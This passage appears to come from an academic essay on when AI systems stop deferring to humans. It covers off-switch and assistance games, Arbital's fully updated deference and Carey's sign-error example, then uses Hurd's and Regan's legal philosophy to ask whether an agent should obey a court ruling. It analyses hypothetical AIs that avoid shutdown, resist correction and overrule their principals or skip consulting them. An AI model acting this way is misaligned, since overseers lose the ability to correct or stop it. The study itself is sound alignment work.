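They also use maximum likelihood to help a robot detect that its model is missing something. The robot obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulations, and checks whether preferences fitted to each order alone would have led it to the same action. If too many orders fail the check, it goes on obeying. In the simulations, this raised the reward of robots whose models were missing features and did not lower it for the others. The check would help the delivery robot, whose model cannot explain an order for the middle route, but it would not help Rob, because a person who had always liked the aisle would make the same requests for an aisle seat.

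Milli and colleagues think that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that designers should make sure in the meantime that robots err on the side of obedience.

### Fully updated deference

A shutdown instruction is a special case because an AI that complies can no longer learn or act. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a website that explained ideas in AI alignment, describes why this makes it harder to get an AI to accept shutdown by making it uncertain about its goal. The uncertain AI is meant to defer because humans know something about the goal that it does not. But it could instead learn this from them, and would then have no further reason to defer.

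The argument starts with an AI that thinks the true utility function is $U_1$, $U_2$ or $U_3$, each with probability 1/3. No single outcome is nearly best for all three. The AI also believes that the humans know which function is true and will do fairly well according to it if left to themselves. The AI begins to favor and act on $U_1$, then sees its programmers moving towards the shutdown button. It infers that $U_1$ is wrong, which leaves $U_2$ and $U_3$ equally likely.

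The article uses no numbers, but suppose for illustration that the AI can achieve 10 by pursuing the true function and 0 by pursuing a false one, while its best compromise between $U_2$ and $U_3$ achieves 5 whichever is true. Without the AI, the humans would achieve 6, since they know what they want but are less capable. If the AI stayed on to find out which function is true, that would reduce the payoff by 1.

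| What the AI does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Keeps pursuing $U_1$ | 0 |
| Pursues $U_2$ only, or $U_3$ only | 5 |
| Compromises between $U_2$ and $U_3$ | 5 |
| Shuts down and leaves the humans to it | 6 |
| Avoids shutdown, learns which function is true, then pursues it | 9 |

The AI stays on only because the last option is available. Otherwise it would shut down, even though it considers itself far more capable than the humans. It can stay on without expecting to learn everything. If it expects its investigation to point to the true function with probability $q$, avoiding shutdown is worth $10q - 1$, which is more than 6 when $q$ exceeds 0.7.

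The AI also has a reason to stay switched on before it has learned, if it can foresee that it will be better informed later. Arbital adds that the AI would resist attempts to change its starting beliefs, because different ones would lead it to pursue something else.

This is consistent with the theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, because the theorem assumes that the human stops the robot only when stopping it is better. A perfectly rational programmer would therefore compare shutdown with everything the AI might do if left on, including learning and then doing better. If the AI believed its programmers had made that comparison correctly, it would take their move toward the button as evidence that its plan to learn was bad. In the example, it infers only that $U_1$ is wrong, and it stops deferring because it thinks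 the programmers have overlooked or misjudged what it could do later.

One might try to keep the AI permanently uncertain, and an AI can run out of evidence before it becomes certain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves a limit on what a robot can infer from an action that suits two different goals. Suppose Alice either wants coffee in particular or would be equally happy with coffee or tea, and Rob, the robot, thinks these equally likely. She makes coffee. Someone who wants coffee would always make it, and someone happy with either would make it half the time, so Rob's probability that she specifically wants coffee rises only to 2/3, even if she never makes mistakes.

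Rob could settle this by asking her, so he still has a reason to consult her. An AI would stay uncertain permanently only if nothing humans did could reveal which function was true. But Arbital points out that the AI defers only because it believes human behavior follows the true function, and if it does, the AI can learn from that behavior. If the behavior were ambiguous because it served all the remaining candidate functions well, the AI could probably serve all of them even better. If the AI's uncertainty had no connection to human behavior, it would have no reason to defer, and it would pursue the probability-weighted average of the candidates as a fixed goal.

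Defenders of assistance games reply that fully updated deference is not a separate problem from false beliefs. If the AI is right that it would achieve 9 where the humans would achieve 6, shutting it down would be bad for the humans by their own standards, and they would leave it on if they knew what it knows. If it is wrong, the fault lies in its beliefs. Perhaps the humans' true utility function was never among its candidates, or perhaps its developers selected for impressive actions more than for accurate beliefs.

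This diagnosis seems correct, but it doesn't restore the protection that uncertainty was supposed to provide. People want to be able to correct an AI largely in case they have given it the wrong goals or starting beliefs. Once the AI has taken in all the evidence, uncertainty will not make it correctable. Its behavior will then be good only if its method of learning leads to the right answer, and designers who had such a method would have much less need to correct it. According to Arbital, designers who gave the AI the right starting beliefs could simply tell it to improve itself as fast as it liked, but any starting beliefs we currently know how to write down would probably lead it to a goal far from what people want.

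How much this matters in practice depends partly on how soon an AI comes close to having all the evidence. While it still has a lot to learn about people, it may have good reason to defer, and research on human preferences might keep pace with research on AI. Uncertainty could then be a useful temporary measure. But the AI in the example stops deferring while it is still far from having all the evidence, when it expects to be right a little over 70% of the time.

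### A mistake the AI cannot represent

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gives a small example of an AI with wrong beliefs. The AI chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows $\theta$, and she can tell the AI what to do. An AI with the correct formula follows her instruction because it reveals $\theta$.

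One time in ten, however, the AI has a sign error and values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. By that formula the action is worth 2 or 54, both more than 1. The faulty AI still learns $\theta$ from the human's instruction, but it takes the risky action whichever value it learns.

The sign error coincides with $\theta = 1$ in 5% of cases. Each of these loses 50, which reduces the average payoff by 2.5. If the human gives the best possible instructions, the overall expected payoff is about −1.05, so she would do better not to use the AI at all. Carey then adds a shutdown option after the risky choice. It doesn't help, because the faulty AI calculates that carrying on is worth more than shutting down. (Hard-wiring the AI to obey the shutdown command does help in this game, but then the AI is no longer deferring because of evidence.)

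Here the AI's beliefs about what the human wants are wrong, which violates a premise of the argument. The AI gives zero probability to an error in its own formula, so no evidence can lead it to suspect one. Carey notes that a wrong prior or discount rate could cause similar trouble, and argues that an AI protected against only some kinds of error will resist correction when it has one of the others. To be safe in every case, it would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey considers this computationally intractable, and thinks designers will have to rely on approximations that could contain errors of their own.

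The example assumes a 10% chance of a sign error that the developers never notice. It doesn't depend much on that figure, which may seem far too high. With a loss of 5,000 instead of 50, a 0.1% chance would be enough to make the expected payoff negative. And a shutdown button, as Carey says, is meant to cover the cases in which other safeguards have already failed.

### What each side knows

An AI can also stop deferring when nobody has made a mistake. This happens in the file-deletion game of Garber and colleagues, which drops the premise that the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows. A second version of the game shows that giving the human more information can make the AI ask less often. In this version, her computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the AI has code of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

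| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of the version number. The best plan is then for the AI to always ask, and for the human to approve if the digit is 2 and refuse if it is 1. This gives an average payoff of 1.

If she can now see the whole version number and the AI still always asks, she approves on 1.1 and 2.0, for an average payoff of 7/6. The average rises to 4/3 if the AI runs code A without asking and asks only about code B. When it asks, she can infer that the code is type B, and she refuses only on version 1.0, where that code would lose 5. But the AI sometimes runs code A on version 1.1, which loses 2, and she can't stop it.

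Garber and colleagues interpret the AI's decision to ask as communication. If the AI asked about everything, its asking would give the human no information. If it could tell her everything it had observed, it could always defer without loss, but a limited channel can make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct games in which allowing the AI one additional message takes it from always deferring to almost never deferring.

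They also consider a human who does not think about what the AI's question implies, which is probably more realistic. Extra information can leave this human worse off, and when it does, even an AI that shares her goals may have a reason to prefer that she know less.

### Agents that prefer not to ask

The argument that a robot should ask before acting also assumes that the robot is certain to update correctly on the answer. Neth argues that a sufficiently advanced AI would not be certain, because it would realize that it is a physical system whose updating could go wrong. Take the hotel that Rob values at somewhere between −5 and 25, and suppose Alice is infallible. If Rob expects to do the opposite of what she says some fraction of the time, the calculation is the same as if Alice gave wrong answers that often. Once that fraction exceeds about 3.8%, Rob books without asking.

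Or the robot may give extra weight to bad outcomes instead of maximising expected utility. Suppose a hotel is equally likely to be worth +10 or −50 to Alice, and she gives the wrong answer 5% of the time. Asking her yields +10 with probability 0.475, −50 with probability 0.025, and 0 otherwise. The expected value is 3.5, so Rob would ask if he maximised expected utility.

A cautious Rob might instead use a simple form of risk-weighted expected utility. It starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of doing at least that well:

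$$-50 + 50 \times 0.975^2 + 10 \times 0.475^2 \approx -0.2.$$

This is below 0, so the cautious Rob switches itself off without asking. It would refuse to hear Alice's answer even if asking carried no penalty. Rob foresees that its rule would make it book the hotel if she said yes, and it considers the small chance of a mistaken yes too dangerous. This failure is relatively safe because the robot does nothing, although inaction can also cause harm. A designer who chose this rule to be cautious might not expect it to reduce the robot's contact with its overseer.

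*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models a human who has trouble telling similar options apart. She sends the robot comparisons, for example that she prefers risotto with more butter, and the robot estimates her tastes from them. If it is certain that its new recipe is slightly better than her usual one, it doesn't ask her, because the dishes are so similar that she might pick the worse one. The premise that fails here is that the human always recognises the better option.

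The same paper simulates 1,000 cases in which a robot receives 30 error-prone comparisons and must decide what to do. One type of robot kept only its single most probable estimate of the human's tastes, much as an ordinary neural network would, and never deferred. Three other types kept some measure of their uncertainty, and each deferred in some cases. All four received the same comparisons, so the single-estimate robot's confidence came from how its designers had built it to process evidence.

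### Warranted and unwarranted fading

That robot and the Rob who has handled a hundred of Alice's flights both stop deferring because they are confident, but only Rob has good reason to be. Fading deference is warranted when the AI's judgment on the disputed matter has become better than the human's, and unwarranted when the AI only believes it has. Carey's faulty AI is a clear case of unwarranted fading. In the second file-deletion game, the fading is warranted, although the human will sometimes suffer a loss she could have prevented. The disagreement over fully updated deference is largely about which kind of fading to expect from a very capable AI.

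The AI's own calculation cannot separate the two, because it uses the AI's beliefs whether or not they are right. The difference appears in how often the AI is right when it overrules the human. When Alice really has one favorite seat, Rob eventually overrules 20% of her requests and is right almost every time. When she prefers the aisle on long flights and three flights in ten are long, Rob overrules 38% of her requests and is right in only 37% of those cases. Its confidence is close to 100% in both versions. To calculate how often Rob is right, however, someone has to know what Alice actually wanted, and Rob has decided not to trust her requests.

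Rob might notice that something is wrong, since it expected to overrule 20% of Alice's requests and is overruling nearly twice as many. But if it is also estimating how often she makes mistakes, the simplest explanation within its model is that she asks for the wrong seat 38% of the time. Rob then treats her attempts to correct it as evidence that she is less reliable than it thought, which gives it even less reason to listen to her.

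An AI can also be right to defer less over time in some cases and wrong in others that look the same to it. If only one flight in ten is long, Rob books the right seat 90% of the time when it stops deferring, compared with 80% when it obeys. Judged by those totals, Rob is right to stop deferring, but it would still put Alice in a window seat on every long flight, however often she asked for the aisle.

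## Law as evidence: Hurd's and Regan's accounts of legal authority

Some legal philosophers think people's only reason to follow the law is the kind the robots in the off-switch and assistance games have for following a human. On this evidential account, law has at most theoretical authority, meaning that it can indicate what people ought to do but cannot make it the case that they ought to do it.

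Heidi Hurd, an American legal philosopher, reaches this view mainly by rejecting the alternatives. Hurd begins with a driver at a red light at two in the morning. The road is empty, the night is clear, and nobody would be worse off if she drove on. If the light were advice, it would be bad advice, and she could ignore it. If it were a request, she could weigh it against her wish to get home. Most drivers treat it as a command and wait. Hurd concludes that treating the light as a command cannot be rational.

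### Three definitions

The umbrella example separated advice, requests and commands. Hurd also gives each of the corresponding kinds of authority a definition, in which X is the speaker and Y the person addressed:

- X has theoretical authority for Y if and only if X's saying that Y ought to do something gives Y a reason to believe that there are reasons to do it.
- X has influential authority over Y if and only if X's trying to get Y to do something gives Y a new reason to do it.
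- X has practical authority over Y if and only if X's telling Y to do something gives Y a new reason to do it that is sufficient by itself.

The important phrase in the definition of practical authority is "sufficient by itself". Hurd takes her explanation of it from Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher whose theory she is attacking. Raz thought that a binding directive gives both a reason to do the act and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If a court orders a defendant to pay compensation, then on the traditional view the order is a reason to pay, and it also bars the defendant from refusing because of the arguments that failed at trial.

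### The argument against practical authority

Rational people act on the balance of reasons as they see it. They are supposed to obey a command even when that balance favors disobeying, which seems to require them to be irrational.

Raz replied that there are two levels of reasons. First-order reasons count for or against an action, and second-order reasons concern which first-order reasons a person may act on. A directive can change the second-order reasons, so someone who obeys against the balance of first-order reasons may still be doing what she ought to do, all things considered. *Requiem for a Concept* (Moore 2023) discusses Raz's example of a soldier who is ordered to take a civilian's van. The soldier is convinced that the reasons favor disobeying, but thinks that a soldier is not entitled to act on a complete assessment of them.

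That example shows that people do think this way. To show that it can be rational, Raz described a woman who receives a business proposal at the end of an exhausting day and must answer that evening. She turns it down because she is tired, even though it looks good to her. Raz took her tiredness to be a reason not to act on the balance of reasons as she sees it.

Hurd thinks the woman's tiredness is just evidence that she has misjudged the balance of reasons. For example, suppose the deal gains 10 if it is sound and loses 20 if it is not, and that deals she judges sound are sound 80% of the time when she is rested and 60% when she is tired. Accepting is then worth 4 on average if she is rested and −2 if she is tired. She should refuse when tired, but only because the ordinary balance of reasons, corrected for her likely mistakes, is against the deal.

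Promises seem to offer Raz more support. A brother promises to look after his mother so that his sister can go on vacation, but he tires of it after a few days and hires a companion instead. Many people would say that his promise barred him from weighing his own inconvenience. Hurd accepts this, but replies that when the balance of reasons is against it, keeping a promise is no more obviously rational than obeying a law.

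Her main argument has nine steps, here slightly simplified:

1. A command bars a person from acting on the reasons against the commanded act, so in practice it bars her from considering them.
2. If it bars her from considering the reasons against the act, then in practice it also bars her from considering the reasons for it, apart from the command.
3. So she should consider only the fact that someone has commanded the act.
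4. If a command could make an act rational on its own, every commanded act would be rational, including standing on one's head or flying a suicide mission.
5. If an act is rational only when it meets some other requirement, a command cannot justify it on its own.
6. Not every commanded act is rational, so a command cannot make an act rational on its own.
7. An act is therefore rational only when it meets some other requirement.
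8. So a rational person must act for reasons other than the command.
9. So it is irrational to act on an exclusionary reason.

Hurd thinks that someone who ignores the reasons against an act can also ignore the reasons for it, because once nothing counts against the act, a single reason in its favor is enough, and the command supplies one.

An obvious reply is that only a legitimate authority's commands bind anyone. Under Raz's normal justification thesis, someone has legitimate authority over you if you comply better with your reasons by following their commands than by judging for yourself. Such an authority's commands would not make just any act rational, but following them would be a good policy. Hurd answers that you can find out whether the authority does better than you only by working out each case yourself and comparing the results. A trial period is not enough, because the authority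 might do worse later, so you would have to keep weighing the reasons that its commands exclude.

Raz had tried to limit how much checking this would take. He distinguished clear mistakes from large ones, using the example of adding thirty numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a decimal fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see that the total is wrong without redoing the sum. Another total might be off by thousands with no sign of it. Raz thought that clear mistakes might undermine an authority's claim to obedience, but that large, hidden ones need not. Hurd replies that a calculator could get every easy sum right and every long one wrong, and only someone who redid the long sums would find out.

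Hurd gives much the same answer to the suggestion that commands exclude only some reasons. A mother who tells her son to take his umbrella may mean him to ignore his embarrassment, but presumably not the fact that the umbrella is broken or belongs to someone else. Because she does not list the exceptions, the son has to work out which considerations would mislead him, which again means weighing the reasons. Hurd makes a similar objection to Stephen Perry's proposal that a directive reduces the weight of opposing reasons without excluding them.

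### How much the argument proves

The first step is the easiest to resist. Moore distinguishes three things that an exclusionary reason could rule out: acting for a certain reason, thinking about it, or counting it when working out what is right. Raz always meant the first, and said that people subject to an authority could think about the merits as much as they liked. Hurd knows this, which is why the step includes the words "in practice". She argues that people who can't act on their own conclusions will find it pointless to reach them, or risky, because the conclusions might tempt them to disobey.

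But the activity is still possible, even if it is pointless or risky. The agent in the recordings case could delete the files after the ruling and note what it would have done otherwise, then obey every later ruling and keep a similar note. It would be obeying the courts while making the comparison that Hurd says practical authority prevents.

The comparison also can't show the agent whether the court is more reliable, which is what she wants from it. Wherever the agent's answer differs from the court's, the agent will think the court is wrong, so a list of disagreements will never persuade it that the court does better. Rob had this problem with Alice's seat requests when his model left out the length of the flight. To learn whether an authority is more reliable than you, you need some test other than your own view of each case.

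Hurd makes a simpler objection in a footnote, that following a generally reliable authority still means acting against the balance of reasons whenever the authority is wrong. This is true, but it helps only someone who can tell when the authority is wrong. If a court is right in 90 cases out of 100 and that person has no idea which ten it gets wrong, the best she can do is comply in all 100, and the evidential account recommends this too. The two theories disagree when she has good grounds for thinking that a particular case is one of the ten. Raz would often still have her comply, because he thought that people who make their own exceptions do worse overall, while Hurd would have her act on what she now believes.

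### A weighty reason instead of a command

Law might give people a new reason to comply without excluding any others. The mother could drop her claim to command and tell her son that her requests should carry unusual weight because he owes her a great deal. He would then nearly always do as she asked, as if she had practical authority. Hurd finds this kind of authority coherent and suspects that it is what most legal theorists really have in mind, but she denies that law has even this.

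To show that it does, someone would have to explain why a law's enactment is itself a reason to obey it, apart from the merits of what the law requires. Hurd considers explanations based on reciprocity, gratitude and consent, and then John Rawls's view that everyone has a natural duty to support just institutions. She tests them by imagining a dictator who enacts the same laws as a democratic majority, with the same results. If democracy deserves support because it tends to produce better laws, then the dictator's identical laws deserve just as much support, and the majority's backing is only a sign that the laws are good.

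The alternative is that democratic laws matter because the procedure is fair and lets people take part. Hurd replies that a fully rational person would value taking part only if it led to better results. Many people would reject this because they think citizens are entitled to a say in the rules they live under, even if experts would write slightly better ones. Hurd reaches the evidential account by ruling out the alternatives, so a reader who values participation for its own sake can accept her whole case against commands and still think that democratic law creates new reasons.

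### Laws as guides to existing obligations

Suppose a legislature requires all contracts to be in writing. Hurd thinks this law is evidence that people already had reasons to write their contracts down, such as preventing fraud and keeping a clear record of what the parties intended. In her view, the law does not give them a new reason to do so.

Hurd regards laws as guides to moral obligations that people have anyway. She explicitly denies that laws are evidence of legal obligations, because she thinks there are no distinctively legal obligations. If most people are more likely than you are to be right about what morality requires, or about how to organize cooperation, then a majority's support for a law is evidence that you should do what it says. On this view, democracy is valuable as a way of finding out what is right.

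Hurd says that it would take a lot of work to show that majorities are good at this, and that the work might not succeed. Even if it did, the result would apply most directly to legislation. Judges don't decide cases by asking what most people want, so a court's reliability would need a separate defense.

She also recommends compliance only "absent reasons to think otherwise". Anyone who follows another's judgment as evidence has to add a condition like this, including the robot in the off-switch game. The citizen and the robot must each decide for themselves when the condition is not met.

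### Recognizing an authority without being one

It may seem that you would have to know what is right already before you could tell who else knows it. Hurd compares the puzzle to looking up a spelling in a dictionary, which apparently requires you to know how to spell the word. People manage with dictionaries by trial and error. For theoretical authorities she proposes two conditions that a person can check without judging the merits of any particular decision:

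- Motivation: the authority must have the right motives for judging what people ought to do, or work under constraints that make it act as if it had.
- Capacity: the authority must have better resources than you have for making the judgment.

Trials illustrate the motivation condition. Each side wants to win and need not care about the truth, but the rules of the contest tend to produce results close to those a sincere inquirer would reach. For capacity, Hurd lists good facilities for finding facts, enough time for deliberation and debate, and the ability to see what one decision implies for others. She notes that we can describe good conditions for scientific research without being able to do the research.

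This is the independent test that comparing answers could not provide. It also weakens Hurd's case against Raz. If outward signs can identify a good adviser without anyone redoing the adviser's work, similar signs could identify an authority that satisfies the normal justification thesis. Hurd can still object to acting against one's own conclusions, but it is harder for her to argue that practical authority would require constant checking.

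If an agent interprets statutes better than judges do, the capacity condition fails when the question is what a statute's words mean, because the court's resources do not exceed the agent's. But most of the resources on Hurd's list are not interpretive skills. A court that has heard two opposing parties present evidence about how companies use recorded calls may know things that the agent doesn't, however well it interprets statutes. This advantage may not last, because an agent with access to the trial record could catch up on the facts and might need only minutes for deliberation that would take judges months.

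The agent would find it harder to match the judges on the motivation condition. It works for a company that gains if the recordings are lawful, and its training may have biased its legal judgment in ways it can't detect. The judges have no stake in the recordings and have to answer the losing side's arguments in public. Disinterested people can still be badly mistaken, but an agent that was sure of its abilities and less sure of its impartiality would have some reason to regard the court as better placed overall.

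Hurd's definition of theoretical authority is much less demanding than these conditions. It requires only that the authority's statement give you a reason to believe something, and a statement from a less capable source can do that. In the recordings case, the agent trusted the court less than itself, but the ruling was still enough to make it delete the files. So if a highly capable agent concluded that a court was no better placed than itself, it would lose its reason to adopt the court's answer as its own, but it could still have reason to take the ruling into account.

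### Regan's indicative reasons

Donald Regan, another American legal philosopher, reached a similar view while staying much closer to Raz. Regan (1990), in *Reasons, Authority, and the Meaning of “Obey”*, builds on a distinction from his 1986 essay *Law's Halo*. An intrinsic reason is a fact that matters in itself, while an indicative reason is a fact that points to other facts that matter. When a fire sets off a smoke alarm, the fire is an intrinsic reason to leave the building and the alarm is an indicative one. Regan thinks a legal directive is an indicative reason, except in some cases of coordination.

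Regan differs from Hurd here partly in vocabulary. Hurd would call the alarm a reason to believe that you should leave, while Regan also counts it as a reason to leave. His usage is closer to ordinary speech, and it lets him say that law gives people reasons to act without conceding that it adds to the reasons that ultimately matter.

Regan agrees with much of Raz's account but finds an incongruity in it. The normal justification thesis treats an authority as helping people do what they already have reason to do. This doesn't imply that the authority's directives matter in themselves, just as a good map doesn't give you a reason to visit the places on it.

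The difference shows when an authority that usually does better than you in some kind of case makes an obvious error in one such case. If its general success turned its directives into intrinsic reasons, the mistaken directive should be one too. Raz declined to commit himself, and suggested that the open question was whether a clear mistake puts a directive outside the authority's jurisdiction. Regan replies that people don't normally think an error of judgment has that effect. His own account avoids the problem, because a directive you know to be mistaken no longer indicates anything.

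Coordination problems are harder for an evidential account to explain. Before there is a rule about which side of the road to drive on, neither side is correct, so a law requiring people to drive on the left can't be evidence that the left was already correct. Regan accepts that a directive may do more than indicate the right choice here. By making one option stand out, it leads people to expect others to choose it, which gives them a reason to choose it too. He still denies that the directive is an intrinsic reason, because its importance comes from what it causes. He notes that Raz himself thought people could ignore a government's attempt to start a coordinating practice if the practice didn't catch on.

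This amendment is sensible, but it means the slogan "law is only evidence" can't be quite right. A law can also change the facts, and a confident agent can't dismiss the new facts just because it would have chosen a different rule.

### Indicator rules and double-counting

Some indicative reasons are so reliable that people can use them in place of the reasons they point to. Regan called such a reason an indicator rule in *Authority and Value*, his 1989 article on Raz's political philosophy. A person who uses one follows the directive and stops weighing the considerations behind it. Regan thinks authoritative directives often have this kind of exclusionary force, so he can account for much of the behavior Raz wanted to explain.

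Hurd illustrates the idea with a client whose lawyer tells her that her will needs two witnesses. She could have gathered support for this from law books, friends and television programs. If the lawyer's advice sums up all the evidence she would have found in those sources, she can rely on the advice or on the sources, but giving both full weight would count the same reasons twice.

Raz thought that arbitration carries the same danger. The arbitrator's decision already reflects the reasons on each side of a dispute, so the parties would count those reasons twice if they weighed them again alongside the decision. Moore observes that people can double-count reasons only if they are counting them to work out what is right. He argues that if Raz is worried about double-counting, the decision must remove the original reasons from that calculation, and Raz can't be concerned only with the parties'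 motives.

Hurd argues that advice is one more piece of evidence to weigh with everything else a person knows, not a summary of other evidence. A thermometer reading and the ice on a lake both result from the cold, which itself results from atmospheric conditions. If we couldn't count a forecast as evidence in addition to the clouds the forecaster looked at, we couldn't count the thermometer reading in addition to the ice either, and hardly any evidence could support any other.

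Each side is right about some cases, and probability shows which. Suppose the client starts with even odds on whether the law requires two witnesses or one. She finds a book that is right 80% of the time, and the book's answer is two, so the odds are now 4 to 1 in favor of two. Then she asks a lawyer who is also right 80% of the time, and the lawyer also says two.

| Where the lawyer's answer comes from | Odds in favor of two witnesses | Probability |
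|---|---|---|
| Her own research, with errors independent of the book's | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| The same book half the time, otherwise her own research | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| Always the same book | 4 to 1 | 80% |

If the lawyer did her own research, Hurd is right that the client should add the advice to the evidence he already had. If the lawyer looked in the same book, the advice adds nothing, and a client who claimed 94% confidence would be double-counting. As Hurd says, two pieces of evidence with a common cause can still support each other, but how much weight the second deserves depends on how much someone who already has the first can learn from it.

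Regan's substitution is right when the adviser has already considered everything the client knows. Suppose the book's answer is one witness, and the lawyer has read it and still answers two. If the lawyer is right 95% of the time when she gives this answer, regardless of the book's answer, the client should be 95% confident in two witnesses. If the client counted the book again as separate evidence against the lawyer's answer, her confidence would fall to about 83%.

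The choice between adding and substituting can decide the recordings case. Suppose the agent starts with 0.99 confidence that keeping the recordings is lawful, and the court is again right four times in five. If the agent adds the ruling to its own evidence as an independent piece, its confidence falls only to about 0.96, and it keeps the recordings. If it substitutes the ruling for its own evidence, its confidence falls to 0.2, and it deletes them. Deletion doesn't automatically follow from Regan's account, because he reserves indicator rules for unusually reliable sources, and a well-calibrated agent with 0.99 confidence would not count this court as one.

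### When to stop looking

On Hurd's account, too, advice can end an inquiry. A patient who knows no medicine and hears from a doctor that only a certain diet will save her life has little left to think about. Hurd explains this with a general rule of thumb that people should stop inquiring when their evidence for a conclusion is good enough compared with the other evidence they might collect. The rule also covers evidence that doesn't come from experts, so someone who has watched a bumblebee fly can stop asking whether bumblebees can fly.

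For most citizens, this rule supports going along with courts. Reading a statute and its history takes days, and an untrained reader probably wouldn't improve on the judges. But the rule doesn't consider where the good evidence came from, so a confident agent could apply it before looking at the ruling. In the recordings case, a ruling from a court that is right four times in five can change the agent's decision only if the agent's starting odds are below 20 to 1 (a confidence of about 0.952). An agent above that level would keep the recordings whatever the court said. It would have no reason to spend any effort reading the ruling if it valued the ruling only as a report of the court's answer. But an opinion may contain an argument that the agent has missed, and an agent that allowed for this would have more reason to read it.

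### Allies and critics

Gur (2019), in *Legal Facts and Reasons for Action*, reports that views of this general kind, which are skeptical or "deflationary" about law's power to give reasons, are increasingly dominant. They typically hold that law can indicate reasons or trigger existing ones, but can't create new ones.

Larry Alexander, whom Hurd cites in support, agrees with her only in part. In his 1990 article *Law and Exclusionary Reasons*, he also holds that law has only theoretical authority, but he thinks officials may have good grounds for demanding compliance as if its authority went further. Hurd calls this argument subtle and says it concerns how law should guide people, not what authority it has.

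Moore rejected Raz's theory before Hurd did, but he is less willing to reduce law to evidence. In a 1989 article that Hurd quotes, he argued that authoritative norms, including laws, give new reasons that may be very weighty but don't exclude others. He now groups laws and judicial decisions with promises and consent, as things that create obligations or that people at least commonly believe create them. He treats expert advice separately because it changes only what people should believe about their reasons. Even so, he thinks advice can be exclusionary in a modest sense, because if an expert's decision is probably better than any you would reach by starting again, you have a reason not to reopen the question. Hurd gets nearly the same result from her stopping rule.

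A recent criticism attacks Regan from the opposite direction, arguing that he needs the new reasons he denies. Kokešová (2025), in *Donald Regan vs. servisní koncepce autority*, restates his theory in the terms of the philosopher David Enoch, who distinguishes three ways of giving someone a reason:

- Triggering: a pedestrian steps into the road, and the driver's standing reason not to kill people becomes a reason to brake.
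- Epistemic: a doctor points out that a patient's illness gives her a reason to seek treatment.
- Robust: a manager tells an employee to write a particular document, which triggers a general reason to follow the manager's instructions and also creates a new reason to write that document.

Kokešová concludes that authority gives new reasons even on Regan's account, where directives look epistemic, like the doctor's remark. She treats adopting an indicator rule as a robust way of giving oneself a reason, much like making a promise. She acknowledges that Enoch's list of robust reasons contains only requests, promises and commands, though he doesn't say the list is complete.

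Whether this succeeds depends on whether people can bind themselves just by deciding something. Raz thought they could, but Moore thinks an earlier decision, perhaps made when one's judgment was better, is at most evidence of what would be best. Regan describes an indicator rule as a special use that people make of a reliable indicator, which is closer to Moore's view. If Kokešová is right, an agent that had adopted a rule of following appeals courts would have a reason, independent of its confidence about the statute, to delete the recordings. If Moore is right, the agent would have only evidence that the rule was good, and enough contrary evidence could persuade it to drop the rule.

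## What a court ruling is evidence of

So far the agent in the recordings case has treated the appeals court's ruling as evidence of what the statute permits. Hurd would have the agent ask what morality requires. Other lawyers have treated rulings as evidence of old customs, of what a legislature meant, or of what judges will do next. An agent can be nearly certain about one of these and know little about another. So the claim that a ruling is evidence is incomplete until we say what it is evidence of, and until then we can't tell whether deference will fade.

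### What morality requires

On Hurd's account, the agent wants to know whether the company ought to keep the recordings, and the ruling is indirect evidence of this. The court's reading is evidence of what the statute says, and the statute is evidence of what people ought to do. If the court misread the statute, the legislature may never have objected to keeping recordings, and the ruling is much weaker evidence of what the majority thought.

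But a court may also have learned facts that matter morally even if it misread the statute. Suppose customers testified that they had discussed their health on the phone and didn't know anyone was recording them. An agent might then be 99% sure that the statute permits the recordings but only 60% sure that keeping them wrongs nobody. If the original payoffs depend on the moral question, keeping the recordings has an expected payoff of 6 × 0.6 − 5 = −1.4, so the agent deletes them.

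An agent that asks the moral question can also stop deferring sooner. Even if it agreed with the court about the statute, it could keep the recordings if it was confident that doing so did not wrong the customers. Hurd's citizen may depart from legally correct rulings as well as mistaken ones.

### What the law already was

An older tradition, which lawyers call the declaratory theory, treats a ruling as evidence of law that already existed. Leggatt (2024), in *Precedent in English Law*, finds it in the work of Matthew Hale, an English chief justice who died in 1676. Hale held that only the king and Parliament could make law. He thought the common law, the part of English law not found in statutes, drew its force from long custom, and that judges' decisions carried great weight in declaring what that law was. A century later Blackstone, in *Commentaries on the Laws of England*, called judicial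 decisions the "most authoritative evidence" of such customs. If a decision proved manifestly absurd or unjust, later judges would say that it had never been law, because the earlier court had been wrong about the custom.

The theory leaves open when a judge should stop deferring. Hale's contemporary John Vaughan said in 1672 that a judge who thought an earlier judgment mistaken should not repeat it, because that would wrong every later litigant with a similar claim. Blackstone told judges to set aside their private judgment and follow precedents unless they were "flatly absurd or unjust". Both men thought of decisions as evidence, but Blackstone required more than a judge's belief that the earlier decision was mistaken.

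Blackstone also thought that a decision could turn a point that was "uncertain, and perhaps indifferent" into a permanent rule. In such a case there may have been no earlier answer for the decision to be evidence of. Regan later made much the same exception for coordination problems.

The declaratory theory suited customary law because people had few ways besides court rulings to find out what the custom was. The American judge Clarence Thomas (2019), in *Gamble v. United States*, argues that precedent carried so much weight in England because past decisions were among the only documents that identified the governing customs. US federal judges mostly apply written law, which they can read for themselves, so Thomas thinks precedent has lost most of its old force for them.

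The agent is in the same position as those judges. If the rule about recordings were an unwritten custom, the agent might start with even odds, and a ruling from a court that is right four times in five would leave it 80% sure that keeping them was forbidden. But it has read the statute and starts nearly sure that keeping them is lawful, so after the same ruling it still thinks the court is probably wrong. Hale thought a court's decision was better evidence of the law than any private person's opinion, partly because the king had chosen the judges for that work. That was reasonable in his day, but it may not hold for an AI system that has read every reported case.

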